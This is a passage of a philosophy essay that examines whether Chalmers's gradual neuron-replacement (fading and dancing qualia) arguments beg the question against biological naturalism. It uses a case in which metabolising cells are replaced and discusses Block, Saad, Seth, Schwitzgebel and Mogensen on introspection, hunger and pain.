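Godfrey-Smith's examples are strongest where metabolism affects signals, but a defender of invariance has an obvious reply to these, which is to build chips that drift with use as neurons do. Godfrey-Smith notes that engineers can program such changes in. The hard case is self-production apart from its effects on signalling. The dilemma has a gap here, because Chalmers's definition of functional organisation requires components whose states depend on one another in the right way, but doesn't require the components to make one another.

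Boden describes a computer model from the 1970s in which Milan Zeleny simulated the formation of a cell on a two-dimensional grid, using about twenty simple rules. Catalysts turn units of raw material into links, the links join into chains, and a chain eventually closes to form a membrane. The membrane keeps the catalysts inside, lets raw material in and mends itself when it breaks. However, the simulation only changes the states of squares on the grid and produces no matter. Zeleny did not regard it as alive, and neither did Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who developed the concept of autopoiesis. For all three, a living system has to produce itself in physical space.

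Each of Henrietta's chips could contain a far more detailed model of this sort. The model would track the molecules that the lost neuron would have made and broken down, and adjust the chip's signals to match. This would restore every dependency among states, including those that ran through the cell's self-repair. By Boden's standard, Henrietta would still not be alive. If restoring these dependencies is enough for sameness of organisation, she would be a lifeless functional isomorph of a living person, and the fading argument would apply to her in full.

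A defender can still point out that the memory cells in a chip go on existing whatever values they hold, while a neuron that stops making its membrane soon ceases to exist. Engineers could wire each chip to burn out whenever the modelled repairs failed, but that would copy only how the neuron dies, not how it builds itself. To insist that building matters, the defender could say that Chalmers's definition is too narrow and that a system's organisation includes which parts make which. Alternatively, the defender could accept his definition and deny invariance, holding that feeling depends on something more than organisation in his sense. Either way, the defender has to explain why making parts should matter to hunger when a model of the process has all the same effects on what Henrietta says and does.

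Lycan thought that a machine could show such usual marks of life as moving by itself, growing, regulating its functions and reproducing, but that it very likely could not metabolise. He asked why metabolising should decide whether something has experiences, and found it hard even to imagine a plausible argument that it does. He also joked that anyone who says Henrietta was alive and no longer is ought to arrange her funeral, which would be easy to plan because she could choose her own hymns. The joke makes it awkward to say that Henrietta has died, but a biological naturalist can accept that an organism has come to an end while a device goes on talking. Lycan's question about metabolism is more serious. The dilemma can stop metabolic replacement from refuting biological naturalism, but it gives no reason to think that self-production has anything to do with feeling. That reason would have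 to come from a theory of what feelings are and why living things have them.

### Glial cells and changing molecules

Chalmers answered the worry about glial cells by saying that chips would replace them too. The same answer can be given for metabolism, and it works for much of what glial cells do. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, take up glucose from the blood when nearby neurons are active and carry potassium away from active synapses, two processes that Cosmelli and Thompson mention. In each case the astrocyte does something for neighbouring cells, so a device that did the same for them could replace it.

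Because a cell produces itself, "replacing" it is ambiguous. The surgeons could install another thing that produces itself, which would be metabolism again, or something that lasts without doing so. If robots rebuild Henrietta's chips, something must also rebuild the robots. If the robots and the chips rebuild one another from raw materials, the whole arrangement produces itself, and it becomes hard to say why it is not alive. Boden might still refuse to call it alive, since she thinks that metabolism in the full sense necessarily involves interlocking biochemical processes. A biological naturalist who agreed with her would need a reason to prefer chemistry to machinery that did the same work, which again raises the question of why materials matter.

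Chalmers raises a more direct challenge in his dancing qualia argument, where he notes that the brain's molecules change all the time. He adds that evolution selects for stable brain functions but not for constant non-functional properties. He sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should affect experience when these ordinary changes do not, and he concludes that "the only place to draw a principled line is at the functional level".

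The argument looks powerful when applied to hunger. Most of the proteins that were in Henrietta's hypothalamus last year have since broken down, and new ones have replaced them. If her hunger before lunch still feels the same, it cannot depend on those particular molecules. The surgeons are only replacing more of her at once, with a less familiar kind of part.

But metabolism is itself a process of turnover. A cell breaks down its old proteins and makes new ones, and this activity continues as its molecules are exchanged. The activity stops when a chip replaces a neuron. A choir may replace all its singers over twenty years and still be a choir, but that doesn't show that loudspeakers could replace them. Chalmers's argument therefore counts against anyone who ties hunger to particular molecules, which biological naturalists don't need to do. They can draw a line between changes by which a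 cell maintains itself and changes that end its self-maintenance. This line is principled in that it doesn't depend on an arbitrary percentage or a favoured chemical element, though that is not yet evidence that feeling follows it.

Drawing the line there also creates a difficulty about time. In Chalmers's switching experiment, the neural circuit stays attached to its inputs while the silicon one is in control. If Henrietta needs the circuit for hunger, its cells go on burning glucose and rebuilding themselves throughout, and the switch changes only whether they influence the rest of her brain. A defender might say that hunger requires self-producing cells to do the signalling. Hunger would then come and go with the switch while Henrietta noticed nothing, which Chalmers finds incredible. Or the defender might tie hunger to self-production over a longer period. A neuron can survive a brief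 pause in making proteins, so a one-second switch would not matter, but a permanent switch to silicon would have to matter eventually. Maturana and Varela hold that a living system that loses its autopoiesis has died, and they allow no interruptions. Boden, however, would not call a frozen spore dead even if its metabolism turned out to have stopped altogether, provided that it could start again. On her view, a biological naturalist would have to say how long the cells behind Henrietta's hunger could stop producing themselves before the hunger stopped too, and the answer does not follow from the concept of metabolism.

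## Whether the argument begs the question against biological naturalism

A biological naturalist may object that the replacement argument begs the question by assuming that self-production doesn't matter to feeling. They can raise this objection even without a theory of why it does matter. An argument begs the question if one of its premises restates the conclusion, or if nobody would have reason to accept the premise without already accepting the conclusion.

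Suppose a prosecutor argues that a man was in a jeweller's shop on Tuesday because he stole a watch there that day. The argument is circular, because the jury can't believe in the theft without already believing that he was there. If the prosecutor relies on camera footage instead, the man may say that the figure on the screen is someone else. The premise that the footage shows him is then disputed and may be false, but the argument isn't circular, because jurors can study the footage without first deciding where he was.

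A critic who says an argument begs the question has to identify a premise and show that its only support comes from the conclusion. Anyone who denies the conclusion of a valid argument has to deny a premise, and if that were enough to make the argument circular, no valid argument could count against anyone.

### The exchange between Tye and Block

Block made the charge in *Blockheads!* (2019), a collection of essays on his philosophy with his replies. *Ep. 223* (2019) of the podcast The Partially Examined Life introduces Michael Tye's essay in the collection, *Homunculi Heads and Silicon Chips*, as a variation on Chalmers's fading argument. Tye agrees with Chalmers that a chip with the right inputs and outputs would leave the brain's functional organisation unchanged, and he sees no reason why such chips couldn't be made of silicon. He then asks whether the person's experience would change.

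Block answered in *Fading Qualia: A Response to Michael Tye*. He first questions whether neurons could be copied well enough. Some neurotransmitters seep slowly into the fluid between cells, and some neurons are joined by gap junctions, channels through which many kinds of molecule pass directly from one cell to the next. These processes may be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space. But he then assumes that "the scenario that Chalmers describes is indeed possible", so his charge that the argument begs the question doesn't depend on neurons being hard to copy. Godfrey-Smith (2023) quotes the exchange in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* and sums up the charge. Even if the replacement made no difference to behaviour, it would be circular to say that this shows experience cannot change, because whether it changes is the question.

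The charge fits Block's wider view, which Pautz and Stoljar describe in their *Introduction* to the collection as a kind of separatism about consciousness. Block thinks the right functional properties are enough for beliefs, desires and intelligence, but not for experience. One of his examples is Commander Data, an android who matches human beings in every causal relation that common-sense psychology recognises, but whose brain might be made of silicon chips. Block thinks Data has beliefs, but says we have no conception of what would make it rational to believe either that Data is conscious or that he isn't. Anyone who agrees will be suspicious of any argument that seems to supply the missing grounds. However, Chalmers's isomorphs match people at a much finer grain than Data does, so Block's scepticism about Data doesn't automatically apply to them.

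Godfrey-Smith says he "more-or-less" endorses Block's point. He adds that the replacement cases did put a lot of pressure on biological views, given the argument's assumption that the system works in exactly the same way after the physical change. His more basic objection is that no replacement would work in exactly the same way. His acknowledgment of the pressure seems important, because a purely circular argument would put no pressure on anybody. If biological naturalists feel any, it must come from a premise that has some appeal for them too.

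Seth makes the charge of question-begging more briefly and credits it to Block. He explains that if consciousness depends on the substrate, the person's experience would change as the replacement went on. Chalmers agrees with that conditional, since his reductio supposes that consciousness depends on the substrate and then works out what follows. Seth therefore restates the argument's supposition without showing that the argument is circular.

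In a footnote, Seth also objects that it is hard to learn much about the actual world by "just imagining" situations that the laws of nature probably rule out. This counts against using the argument to support substrate flexibility, but not against invariance.

### Saad's reply and the report that Block changed his mind

The philosopher Bradford Saad, in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, replies that Seth misuses the term "begging the question". According to Saad, the replacement argument follows an ordinary philosophical method. One describes a case, asks what people would say about it before they have a theory, and shows that a theory predicts something that conflicts with their answer. The conflict is a problem for the theory, and one can show this without simply asserting that the theory is false.

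Block has used the same method himself. Functionalism implies that his organised population of China has experiences, but intuitively it doesn't. Block wrote that we may reject functionalism if we have no reason to disregard this intuition. A functionalist could answer that Block begs the question, because the population as a whole would be conscious if functionalism were true. That would be a poor answer, and the charge that Chalmers begs the question against biological naturalism seems no better.

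Saad's defence works for Chalmers's argument, which has the extra premise that it is incredible for someone like Joe, the half-replaced person at the basketball game, to be so wrong about himself. People often give a shorter argument without this premise, in which behaviour stays the same and so experience must too. The shorter argument needs a premise connecting behaviour with experience, and the obvious candidate, that experience can't change unless behaviour does or at least could, is nearly the conclusion. Block's charge is right against this version. It also has some force against Zuboff, who claimed to know *a priori* that a difference in experience with no possible effect on what a person says or does is absurd.

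The method relies on people judging Joe's case without drawing on a theory of mind. If they find Joe incredible only because they already think of a mind as whatever the brain does, their judgement assumes functionalism. Saad calls the judgements pre-theoretical. This is an empirical claim about the people who make them, and it may be truer of some readers than others.

Saad adds that Block has told him he has changed his mind about the charge, but doesn't say why or which parts Block has given up. When the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed Block in January 2026 about whether consciousness needs biology, Block didn't mention the replacement argument or the charge. He did say that he would give even odds on whether consciousness depends on the brain's computations or on the processes beneath them, so even if he has withdrawn the charge, he hasn't become a functionalist.

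### Testing the premises on neurons

Mogensen notes that by 2010 Chalmers considered the fading argument stronger than the dancing one, which reverses his ranking from the 1990s. The fading argument is the better one to test. The test is whether someone undecided about invariance could have a reason to accept each premise.

Chalmers's argument needs a series of small replacements that preserve functional organisation. *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this step circular because it assumes the equivalence of neurons and chips that Chalmers is trying to establish. But his invariance principle is only the conditional claim that if two systems have the same functional organisation, they have the same conscious experience, and the normal way to argue for a conditional is to assume the first part and derive the second. The objection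 is fairer against someone who goes on to conclude that silicon could be conscious, but even then the extra premise about what silicon can do is unsupported rather than circular.

The argument's next premise is that experience must either fade or suddenly vanish. Mogensen describes a third possibility. Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the overall pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because no exact number of neurons makes something a brain. Halfway through, there is no definite answer to whether Joe has his original vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, so he never sees washed-out colours. If Mogensen is right, the premise is false or at least avoidable. But accepting the premise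 doesn't require believing in invariance, and many biological naturalists would probably accept it too.

Chalmers rejects sudden disappearance mainly because the laws of nature are continuous, a reason that has nothing special to do with functions. His supporting point about experience blinking on and off as a single neuron is swapped is weaker than it looks. Mogensen's reply, which also disputes a premise, is that normal experience may already come in separate frames, and that the gaps between them would go unnoticed because nobody is there during a gap to notice it.

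The argument also needs Joe to believe that his experience is vivid. This requires functionalism about belief, the view that beliefs depend on how a system functions, but not functionalism about experience. Block accepts functionalism about belief, so Chalmers can use it against him without begging the question. A stricter biological naturalist could say that only living things have beliefs. Joe would then stop being mistaken once he stopped having beliefs, but because he is half alive, it would be difficult to say when that happened.

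The remaining premise is that nothing is wrong with Joe. Chalmers finds it incredible that a rational being with "no functional pathology" should be so out of touch with its own experience. In 2023 Block published a narrower form of his charge, directed at this phrase. According to Mogensen, Block suggested that on a natural reading Joe does have a pathology, because the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring completely. Chalmers holds that Joe has none because he is functionally isomorphic to a healthy person. Block objects that defining pathology by functional organisation begs the question in this context.

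Block seems right about this. Whether an instrument is working depends on more than its internal parts. A fuel gauge moved from one car to another with a differently shaped tank may give false readings even though nothing in the gauge has changed. If Joe's experience has faded, his introspection is inaccurate too. To know that his introspection is accurate, we would first have to know that his experience hasn't faded, which is what the argument was meant to show.

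Chalmers could repair the argument by leaving health out of it. He could say only that every part of Joe affects its neighbours just as the original part would have, and that a conscious being of this kind is unlikely to be badly wrong about intense experiences it is attending to. Biological naturalists may reject this, but there is some limited evidence for it that doesn't assume invariance. When living people turn out to be badly wrong about their own experience, we can often point to damage or inattention. Mogensen agrees that the argument's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, but he wouldn't be surprised if someone found one, because something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case.

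### Metabolism and the words "same function"

Most of these verdicts also apply to Henrietta's case. The premise about fading or vanishing is open to the same reply, since what counts as a living body may be as vague as what counts as a brain. But the description of the surgery needs more care, because the surgeons say that each new part does the same thing as the old one.

A replacement for a neuron in the visual cortex is naturally said to do "the same thing" if it sends the same signals. For a liver, or any cell considered as a living thing, doing the same thing also includes maintaining itself. Seth counts metabolism, digestion and the circulation of the blood as biological functions, and says that they necessarily involve a particular material property. Saad also recognises causal functions that are tied to a substrate, though he thinks functionalists about the mind usually mean a different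 kind. So if Henrietta's devices don't metabolise, Seth can say that the surgeons have not preserved function at all.

Block's recent distinction between computations and the biological processes that carry them out faces a similar difficulty. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the distinction, points out that whatever carries out a role also plays a lower-level causal role. The disagreement is therefore about which level of function is crucial, and for what. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation leaves out the making of parts, which is the property in dispute, though there is no sign that he framed it to exclude metabolism.

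Leaving metabolism out of the definition of organisation doesn't make the argument circular, because Chalmers may define organisation as he likes if he keeps to the same definition in the conclusion. But the argument risks equivocation. The surgeons preserve function in the narrow sense, and the reader may take this to mean that Henrietta's body still does everything it used to do and that only its material has changed. We can avoid this by saying plainly that her body no longer builds or repairs itself, and then asking whether she would still feel hungry. Some readers will be less confident of their answer when the question is put this way, which suggests that part of their confidence came from the phrase "same function".

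The premise about health is less plausible for Henrietta than for Joe, who still has living tissue and a working body. After her last operation, Henrietta has no living cells, and a doctor who looked for signs of life other than speech and movement would find none. We can say that nothing is wrong with her only if we judge her health by her signals and behaviour alone and treat her loss of self-maintenance as irrelevant.

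A critic of biological naturalism might answer that only faults in the parts that form a person's judgements make her a worse judge of her own feelings. A woman with an artificial hip, for example, can judge her moods as well as anyone. But we are confident of this because nobody thinks moods depend on living hip bones. Some people do think hunger depends on self-producing cells, so the example doesn't help against their view.

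Joe may misjudge his experience, but he is right that the uniforms are red and yellow and the crowd is loud. Henrietta, by contrast, is mistaken about her body if she asks for a sandwich because she thinks it needs the sugar. Someone who accepts that mistake may find it less shocking that she is also wrong about her hunger, especially if they think hunger is partly an awareness of a bodily need. The fairest test would use devices with a limited energy store that she had to fill by eating, because they would remove this mistake without restoring self-production.

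### Which biological naturalists can make the charge

The argument doesn't beg the question against biological naturalists who think that metabolism matters only because of its effects on the brain's signals. They should agree that if a device reproduced all of these effects, Henrietta would be as hungry as before, though they may doubt that anyone could build the device.

Others count self-production as part of the organisation that matters, so on their view Henrietta is no longer an isomorph of her former self. Their view is compatible with invariance, and they don't need to accuse Chalmers of begging the question. They could fairly accuse someone who insisted on the narrow definition of organisation and then claimed to have refuted them. Block's present position may have a similar form, since he told Carroll that he cares about the brain's mechanisms and not its material.

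The charge is strongest when it comes from people who accept the narrow definition and still say that feeling depends on living activity. They may think that feeling is identical to that activity, as in Mogensen's comparison with water, or only that the activity causes it. Saad notes that Seth leaves this open. On either view, Henrietta's introspective reports are no longer connected to what they used to describe, and the claim that nothing is wrong with her assumes that these people are mistaken.

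Even these biological naturalists can't say that the repaired argument begs the question, because it doesn't mention her health. They have to say that she could attend closely to her hunger, sincerely insist that she is ravenous, and yet feel very little. That position is consistent, but if their only reason for it is that feeling requires life, they are begging the question too.

### What a fair version would have to assume

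A version of the argument that was directed at a metabolic theory of feeling and begged no questions would need roughly these assumptions:

1. Surgeons could remove self-production from Henrietta's body in small steps while preserving every signal, including those that depend on a limited store of energy, and everything she says and does.
2. At every step there would be a definite answer to how hungry she felt, and her experience as a whole would not suddenly go out.
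3. Her beliefs about her hunger depend only on what the surgeons have preserved.
4. A conscious person who forms beliefs in this way is not badly wrong about a strong feeling that she is attending to.

None of these is the claim that feeling depends only on signals, and each could be false. The first may fail for physical reasons and the second because of vagueness. Someone who thinks belief also requires life will reject the third.

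The argument needs small steps only if the theory makes all consciousness depend on metabolism, as Seth's does. In that case Henrietta might experience nothing by the end, and the fourth assumption wouldn't apply to her. The argument therefore needs an intermediate stage at which she is still conscious but her hunger has faded. A more modest theory might say that feelings such as hunger need metabolism but seeing and hearing do not. Then the surgeons could make all the replacements in one night. The next day Henrietta would see her kitchen as clearly as ever and believe she was ravenous, but feel no hunger, and the fourth assumption would count against the theory.

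The argument depends mostly on that assumption, which is hard to support with independent evidence. Normally we check what people say about their hunger against how much they eat, how they behave and their hormone levels. The surgeons have kept all of these the same, so the checks would give the same results whether or not the hunger had faded. Evidence for the fourth assumption would have to come from people whose feelings verifiably don't match their bodily signals, or from an account of introspection that doesn't already assume an answer to whether feeling requires metabolism.

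## Whether a half-replaced person could misjudge their own feelings

Chalmers presents the premise about introspection as an observation, not a logical truth. He says that in every familiar case, conscious beings can generally judge their experience accurately "in the absence of distraction and irrationality". The premise allows for slips, inattention and delusion, but rules out someone like Joe, or like Henrietta partway through her operations, whose experience has mostly gone but who still calmly and sincerely describes it as strong. Critics have mostly attacked the premise with examples about colour, so it also matters whether people misjudge hunger, moods and pain more easily.

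### Whose reports deserve trust

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, begins with the argument's intended readers, who are undecided about whether Robot, the fully replaced system, is conscious. Robot says that it has vivid experiences, just as the original person would, but these readers don't take its word for it. If they did, they wouldn't need the argument. Yet Chalmers asks them to find it incredible that Joe, the half-replaced person, could be wrong when he says exactly the same thing.

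Schwitzgebel numbers the series from Entity 0, the original person, to Entity N, which is Robot. Entities N−1 and N differ by one neuron, so it would be odd to trust the first completely and distrust the second. Any fading of experience would probably happen nearer the middle, but the same difficulty arises there. Suppose readers doubt one entity's reports because, like Robot, it may feel nothing. It is then unclear why they should be confident in the reports of an entity a few steps closer to the human end, which may still have some faint experience. They could extend their trust in the human down the series or their distrust of Robot up it, and nothing in the set-up determines where they should stop.

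Chalmers partly answers this by limiting his premise to conscious beings. Without consciousness, he says, there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong, so Robot's false reports are not exceptions. Readers could then trust Joe, who is conscious, while distrusting Robot, which may not be. But Joe's words come from the same pattern of causes as Robot's, and that pattern would produce them whether his experience was vivid, faint or absent. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a deliberately crude model in which an introspection module checks the visual area for an experience of red. If silicon has replaced the visual area and no experience occurs there, the silicon still sends the signal that neurons would have sent, and the module reports red. On this model, we should expect error. Insisting that genuine introspection is never wrong doesn't help, because we would then have to ask whether Joe is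 really introspecting.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, had already made a similar objection to the philosopher Susan Schneider's Chip Test, in which surgeons replace a brain one part at a time and the patient checks after each step whether any experience has gone missing. Schneider wants the test because she doesn't trust what a fully siliconised person would say. Udell and Schwitzgebel call the difficulty an audience problem, since the test is unnecessary for people who already trust silicon, and anyone who distrusts silicon should also distrust the patient's reports during the replacement. In one of their examples, which is close to Henrietta's case, a chip takes over a brain region that normally hosts the experience of thirst. The chip responds to the module's query as the region would have, and the patient concludes that they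 still feel thirsty.

All the accurate judges of experience observed so far have been living animals, and Bayes's rule shows how little their record tells us about Joe. Let A be the observation that healthy living people usually judge their strong feelings correctly. Let F be the hypothesis that feeling depends only on functional organisation, and M the hypothesis that it also depends on metabolism. By Bayes's rule,

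P(M | A) / P(F | A) = [P(A | M) / P(A | F)] × [P(M) / P(F)].

In living people, the organisation and the metabolism always occur together. Both hypotheses therefore seem to predict A about equally well, so the ratio in the first bracket is close to 1 and the observation barely changes the odds.

Chalmers can still appeal to simplicity, since one rule for all conscious beings is simpler than a rule for living ones with exceptions for the rest. Schwitzgebel grants that this would be more elegant, but points out that the argument is meant to persuade people who suspect that nature is inelegant in exactly this respect. He doesn't reject Chalmers's conclusion, and has defended a similar one by arguing that, if the universe contains many behaviourally sophisticated species, humans would have to be very lucky to be among the few made of the right material for consciousness. The fading argument seems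 to keep some force after his objection, but that force comes more from a preference for simple laws than from anything we know about introspection.

### A change of experience and an experience of change

The dancing argument applies the same premise over time by assuming that a person paying attention would notice a large change in experience. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance!* that Chalmers equivocates between a change of experience and an experience of change. They call the person with the switch Bob. CarboBob is the physical system with the original visual cortex connected, and it sees a red apple. SiliBob is the system with the silicon cortex connected, and it sees a blue one. Flipping the switch replaces one system with another whose experience is different, but it doesn't follow that either system experiences the difference. They think Chalmers's picture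 of colours dancing before the eyes is appealing because it suggests a viewer in the rest of the brain who watches whatever each cortex delivers.

They then argue that SiliBob could not notice the change. To notice it, he would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of a red one. In their view, the brain reconstructs a past experience using some of the machinery that produced it, rather than storing the redness. SiliBob's visual machinery is now silicon, so he would remember the apple as having always been blue. They add that his physical state after the flip is the same as it would have been if the silicon cortex had always been connected. In that case there would have been no change to notice, so if experiences depend on physical states, he can't notice one now.

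Faulty memory explains why someone might miss a switch between colours better than it explains why he might miss the fading of a pain. SiliBob needn't be wrong about his present experience. He calls it "red", as he always would have done, and is mistaken only about what he saw a moment ago. When a flip turns a throbbing headache into a twinge, the sufferer may remember the earlier pain as a twinge too, and so notice no drop. But he also says that his head hurts badly now. Faulty memory could explain that mistake only if people judged how bad a pain is purely by comparing it with remembered pains, and all of those had shrunk too.

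Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion by comparing introspection with eyesight. Someone with reliable vision will still mistake a red tree for a green one if a device in between converts the red light into green. He argues that introspection should fail in the same way when a backup circuit feeds the rest of the brain exactly the usual signals. He also notes that people may miss a slight change in a shade of maroon after a blink because their concepts and memories of colour are too coarse. He thinks a person could miss the far larger change from red to blue for a similar reason, since they have no concept or memory that would register it.

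Seth makes the point about change and experience in parentheses, citing work by psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin on change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene. In their best-known experiment, a stranger asks a pedestrian for directions, two people carrying a door walk between them, and a different stranger continues the conversation. About half of the pedestrians didn't notice the switch.

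Saad gives two replies. The first is that these experiments typically involve changes that people aren't attending to, while the subjects of replacement arguments attend closely to the experience that changes. This is mostly right, though the pedestrians were attending to the stranger in some sense, and it is hard to say to which of his features. The second is that the experiments show only that people can miss a change when something interrupts their view. They could notice it if someone told them where to look, whereas Joe could not notice his fading under any conditions.

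Saad's other reply is that the fading argument doesn't depend on change, because it compares different systems rather than one person at different times. This seems decisive against using change blindness to answer it. Henrietta's operations do happen to one person over time, but the argument relies on only one afternoon in the middle of the series, when she would have to be wrong about how hungry she is even if she remembered nothing of earlier lunches.

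### How vagueness and holism could remove the mistake

The critics so far accept that Joe might be wrong about his experience and try to make this less surprising. Mogensen suggests instead that Joe is a borderline case, with no definite answer to whether he still has his original vivid experience. The biological naturalist then need not say that Joe is wrong. This depends on Joe definitely having no other experience. In support, Mogensen assumes that a different experience would have to be a different pattern of brain activity, whereas the chips preserve the original pattern. If so, at no stage is it true that Joe has a faded experience, or that he is conscious and badly wrong about what he experiences, so he is no counterexample to Chalmers's premise.

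Mogensen compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but the statue never becomes a bronze of anyone else. He illustrates his reasoning with a theory about brains, but says it can defend any theory that requires a biological substrate.

Suppose we can acceptably make the word "brain" precise by setting any threshold between 30 and 70 per cent living neurons. A system with 60 per cent living neurons then counts as a brain on three-quarters of these thresholds, and one with 40 per cent counts on one-quarter. On a theory that treats such fractions as degrees of truth, the statement that Joe has his vivid experience becomes less true as his neurons are replaced, though the colours in it don't fade. Joe might still say that he is definitely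 conscious when he is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. But Mogensen points out that nobody has observed how accurately borderline conscious beings describe themselves, so this would not violate any known regularity.

Mogensen adopts neural holism to deal with the case in which surgeons first replace all and only the neurons that encode visual information. Otherwise, one might expect Joe to keep his other experiences and go blind without noticing, which would be as bizarre as the original case. According to neural holism, brain activity that encodes sounds or smells is conscious only as part of a larger, integrated pattern. Since the chips still contribute visual information to that pattern, Joe has either the whole experience or none of it, or it is indeterminate which. People with damage to the visual cortex can still be conscious on this view, because their remaining neurons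 belong to a whole pattern of brain activity from which visual information is missing.

Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it, with some caveats. A philosopher who rejects it might prefer a theory on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity needn't be available for report, so this theory suggests that healthy people can have experiences they can't accurately describe. Chalmers's argument therefore faces a problem whether or not one accepts holism, though Mogensen allows that someone may find another reason for rejecting holism that doesn't cast doubt on introspection.

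Some philosophers think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. If so, there is a particular neuron whose loss means Joe no longer has a brain, and vivid experience disappears suddenly when the surgeons replace it. Mogensen tries to make this less absurd with the example of someone writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in fainter and fainter pencil. The writing fades, but it still describes bright yellow socks until there is no sentence left. An experience might likewise degrade without presenting the world as any dimmer. Mogensen adds that people usually attend to what an experience represents rather than to the experience itself, so it would not be baffling if Joe failed to notice the change.

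Mogensen finds a different defence of sudden disappearance, by Sebastián and Martínez, less convincing. They imagine that the vividness of experience, H, obeys the equation dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵, where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. A positive H stays constant only if H⁴ − H² − L = 0. The larger solution, H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2, exists only while L is at least −1/4. At L = −1/4, H is about 0.71, and if L drops slightly further, the only steady value left is zero. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that H would still pass through the values between 0.71 and zero. Experience would therefore still fade for a time, and the equation alone doesn't determine how many seconds that would take.

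Mogensen's main argument helps biological naturalists who, like Seth, think that all consciousness requires life. It doesn't help the more modest view that only feelings require metabolism, because holism rules out partial losses such as losing hunger while keeping sight. Even Seth would need to show that a conscious experience is a single pattern of living activity across the brain. Each cell carries out its own metabolism, so it isn't obvious that the cells' self-maintenance forms such a pattern, even if their signals do.

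The pencil analogy also works less well for pain than for colour. We can naturally say that brightness belongs to the socks and faintness to the writing, but the awfulness of a migraine seems to belong to the experience itself rather than to anything it represents. If so, a degraded experience might hurt less, and the sufferer would again be wrong about how much it hurts. Philosophers who think that pain represents damage to the body, and represents it as bad, can resist this conclusion, but they then need a similar account of moods, which often don't seem to be about anything in particular.

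### Heartbeats, moods and hunger

People are probably worse at judging their feelings than at judging colours. Two people looking at a tomato can compare what they say, and others soon correct a child who uses "red" wrongly. Nobody else can inspect Henrietta's hunger. Hunger is also easy to confuse with thirst, boredom or anxiety, and someone may realise they were hungry only after eating has made them less irritable.

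Scores on the usual laboratory test of interoception depend partly on what people know about heart rates, so the test is less clear evidence that people are poor judges of their bodily sensations than it first seems. Participants silently count their heartbeats without feeling for a pulse, while a machine records the real number. Researchers commonly score each interval as 1 − |recorded − counted| / recorded. If a participant's heart beats 40 times in 35 seconds and they count 30, they score 0.75. A participant who feels nothing and assumes one beat a second will answer 35 and score 0.875. Scores tend to fall when experimenters ask participants to count only the beats they really feel.

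Even a perfect test of this kind would not show whether a person had misjudged a feeling, which is what matters for the replacement argument. Someone who counts thirty heartbeats when there were forty is wrong about their heart, but may be right that they felt only thirty. To show that they had misjudged the feeling, we would need to know what they felt independently of what they said, and an electrocardiogram doesn't measure that. Nor does a racing pulse prove that a person who says they are calm is wrong about how they feel.

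Studies of mood and pain often face the same problem, but they can compare what people say at different times. Patients who rate their pain during a medical procedure may later judge its overall severity differently, because the worst moment and the last few minutes dominate their memory. This shows that people misremember feelings, but it can't show whether the original ratings were accurate, because the comparison uses them as the standard.

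Schwitzgebel has argued that people are unreliable judges even of their current experience. The clearest evidence is that people disagree. Some think they constantly feel their feet in their shoes, while others think they feel them only when they pay attention. Unless the two groups' experiences differ, many people are wrong about something very ordinary. This is difficult to settle because asking people about their feet draws attention to them and may create the feeling. A vague low mood could be just as hard to check.

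These doubts weaken the premise for faint, diffuse or unattended feelings. Henrietta's mild emptiness before lunch might well fade further without her realising. But defenders of the replacement argument can choose a strong, closely attended feeling as their example. A theory that all feelings require metabolism covers those feelings too, so a single feeling that could not fade unnoticed would be enough to count against it.

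### Severe pain

Suppose Henrietta, halfway through her operations, has a kidney stone. She is doubled over, can think about nothing else and begs for morphine. According to the fading hypothesis, she may feel only a slight ache. This is much harder to believe than the claim that she sees pink where she once saw red, because it seems a person can't be indifferent to agony in the way they can be to a shade of colour.

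The word "seems" is ambiguous in the claim that if something seems to hurt, it does hurt. Part of the difficulty is that the claim sounds right, because a stick can look bent in water without being bent, but a pain's appearance seems to be all there is to it. If "seems" means that Henrietta feels something awful, then she is in pain, but whether she feels it is the question. If it means that she judges herself to be in agony, her judgement might be false.

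Philosophers sometimes cite dental patients as real examples of false judgements about pain. A patient under local anaesthetic cries out when the drill starts. The dentist explains that the nerve is numb and that the patient is feeling vibration and fear, and the patient then stops reporting pain. The patient may never have been in pain, or fear may have briefly caused some. Either way, the patient was frightened and distracted, which Chalmers's premise allows for, and an explanation was enough to change the report. Henrietta, by contrast, could go on insisting that she was in agony however many explanations she heard.

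It is easier to imagine a pain losing its unpleasantness than losing all its qualities at once. Some people given morphine say the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow brain damage, people recognise a pinprick as painful but don't seem to mind it. David Duffy, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, proposed hypnotic analgesia as a better test case than silicon neurons. He imagines one person who says the cold pressor test (holding a hand in icy water) is painful, another who says it is painful but doesn't hurt, and a third who says it isn't painful at all. The last two might be denying what they feel, failing to attend to it, or blocking the signals so that no pain occurs. A fast heartbeat might suggest that they are suffering after all, but it wouldn't settle the matter, because heart rate doesn't measure feelings.

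These cases allow a metabolic theory to make a more specific prediction. As Henrietta's cells stop maintaining themselves, she might keep the stabbing sensation in her side and lose only its unpleasantness. But people on morphine or with asymbolia typically say the pain doesn't trouble them, and they behave accordingly. Their function changes along with their feeling, as it does in Chalmers's example of falling asleep. These cases show that the sensation of pain can remain without its unpleasantness, but not that this can happen while the person still believes they are in agony.

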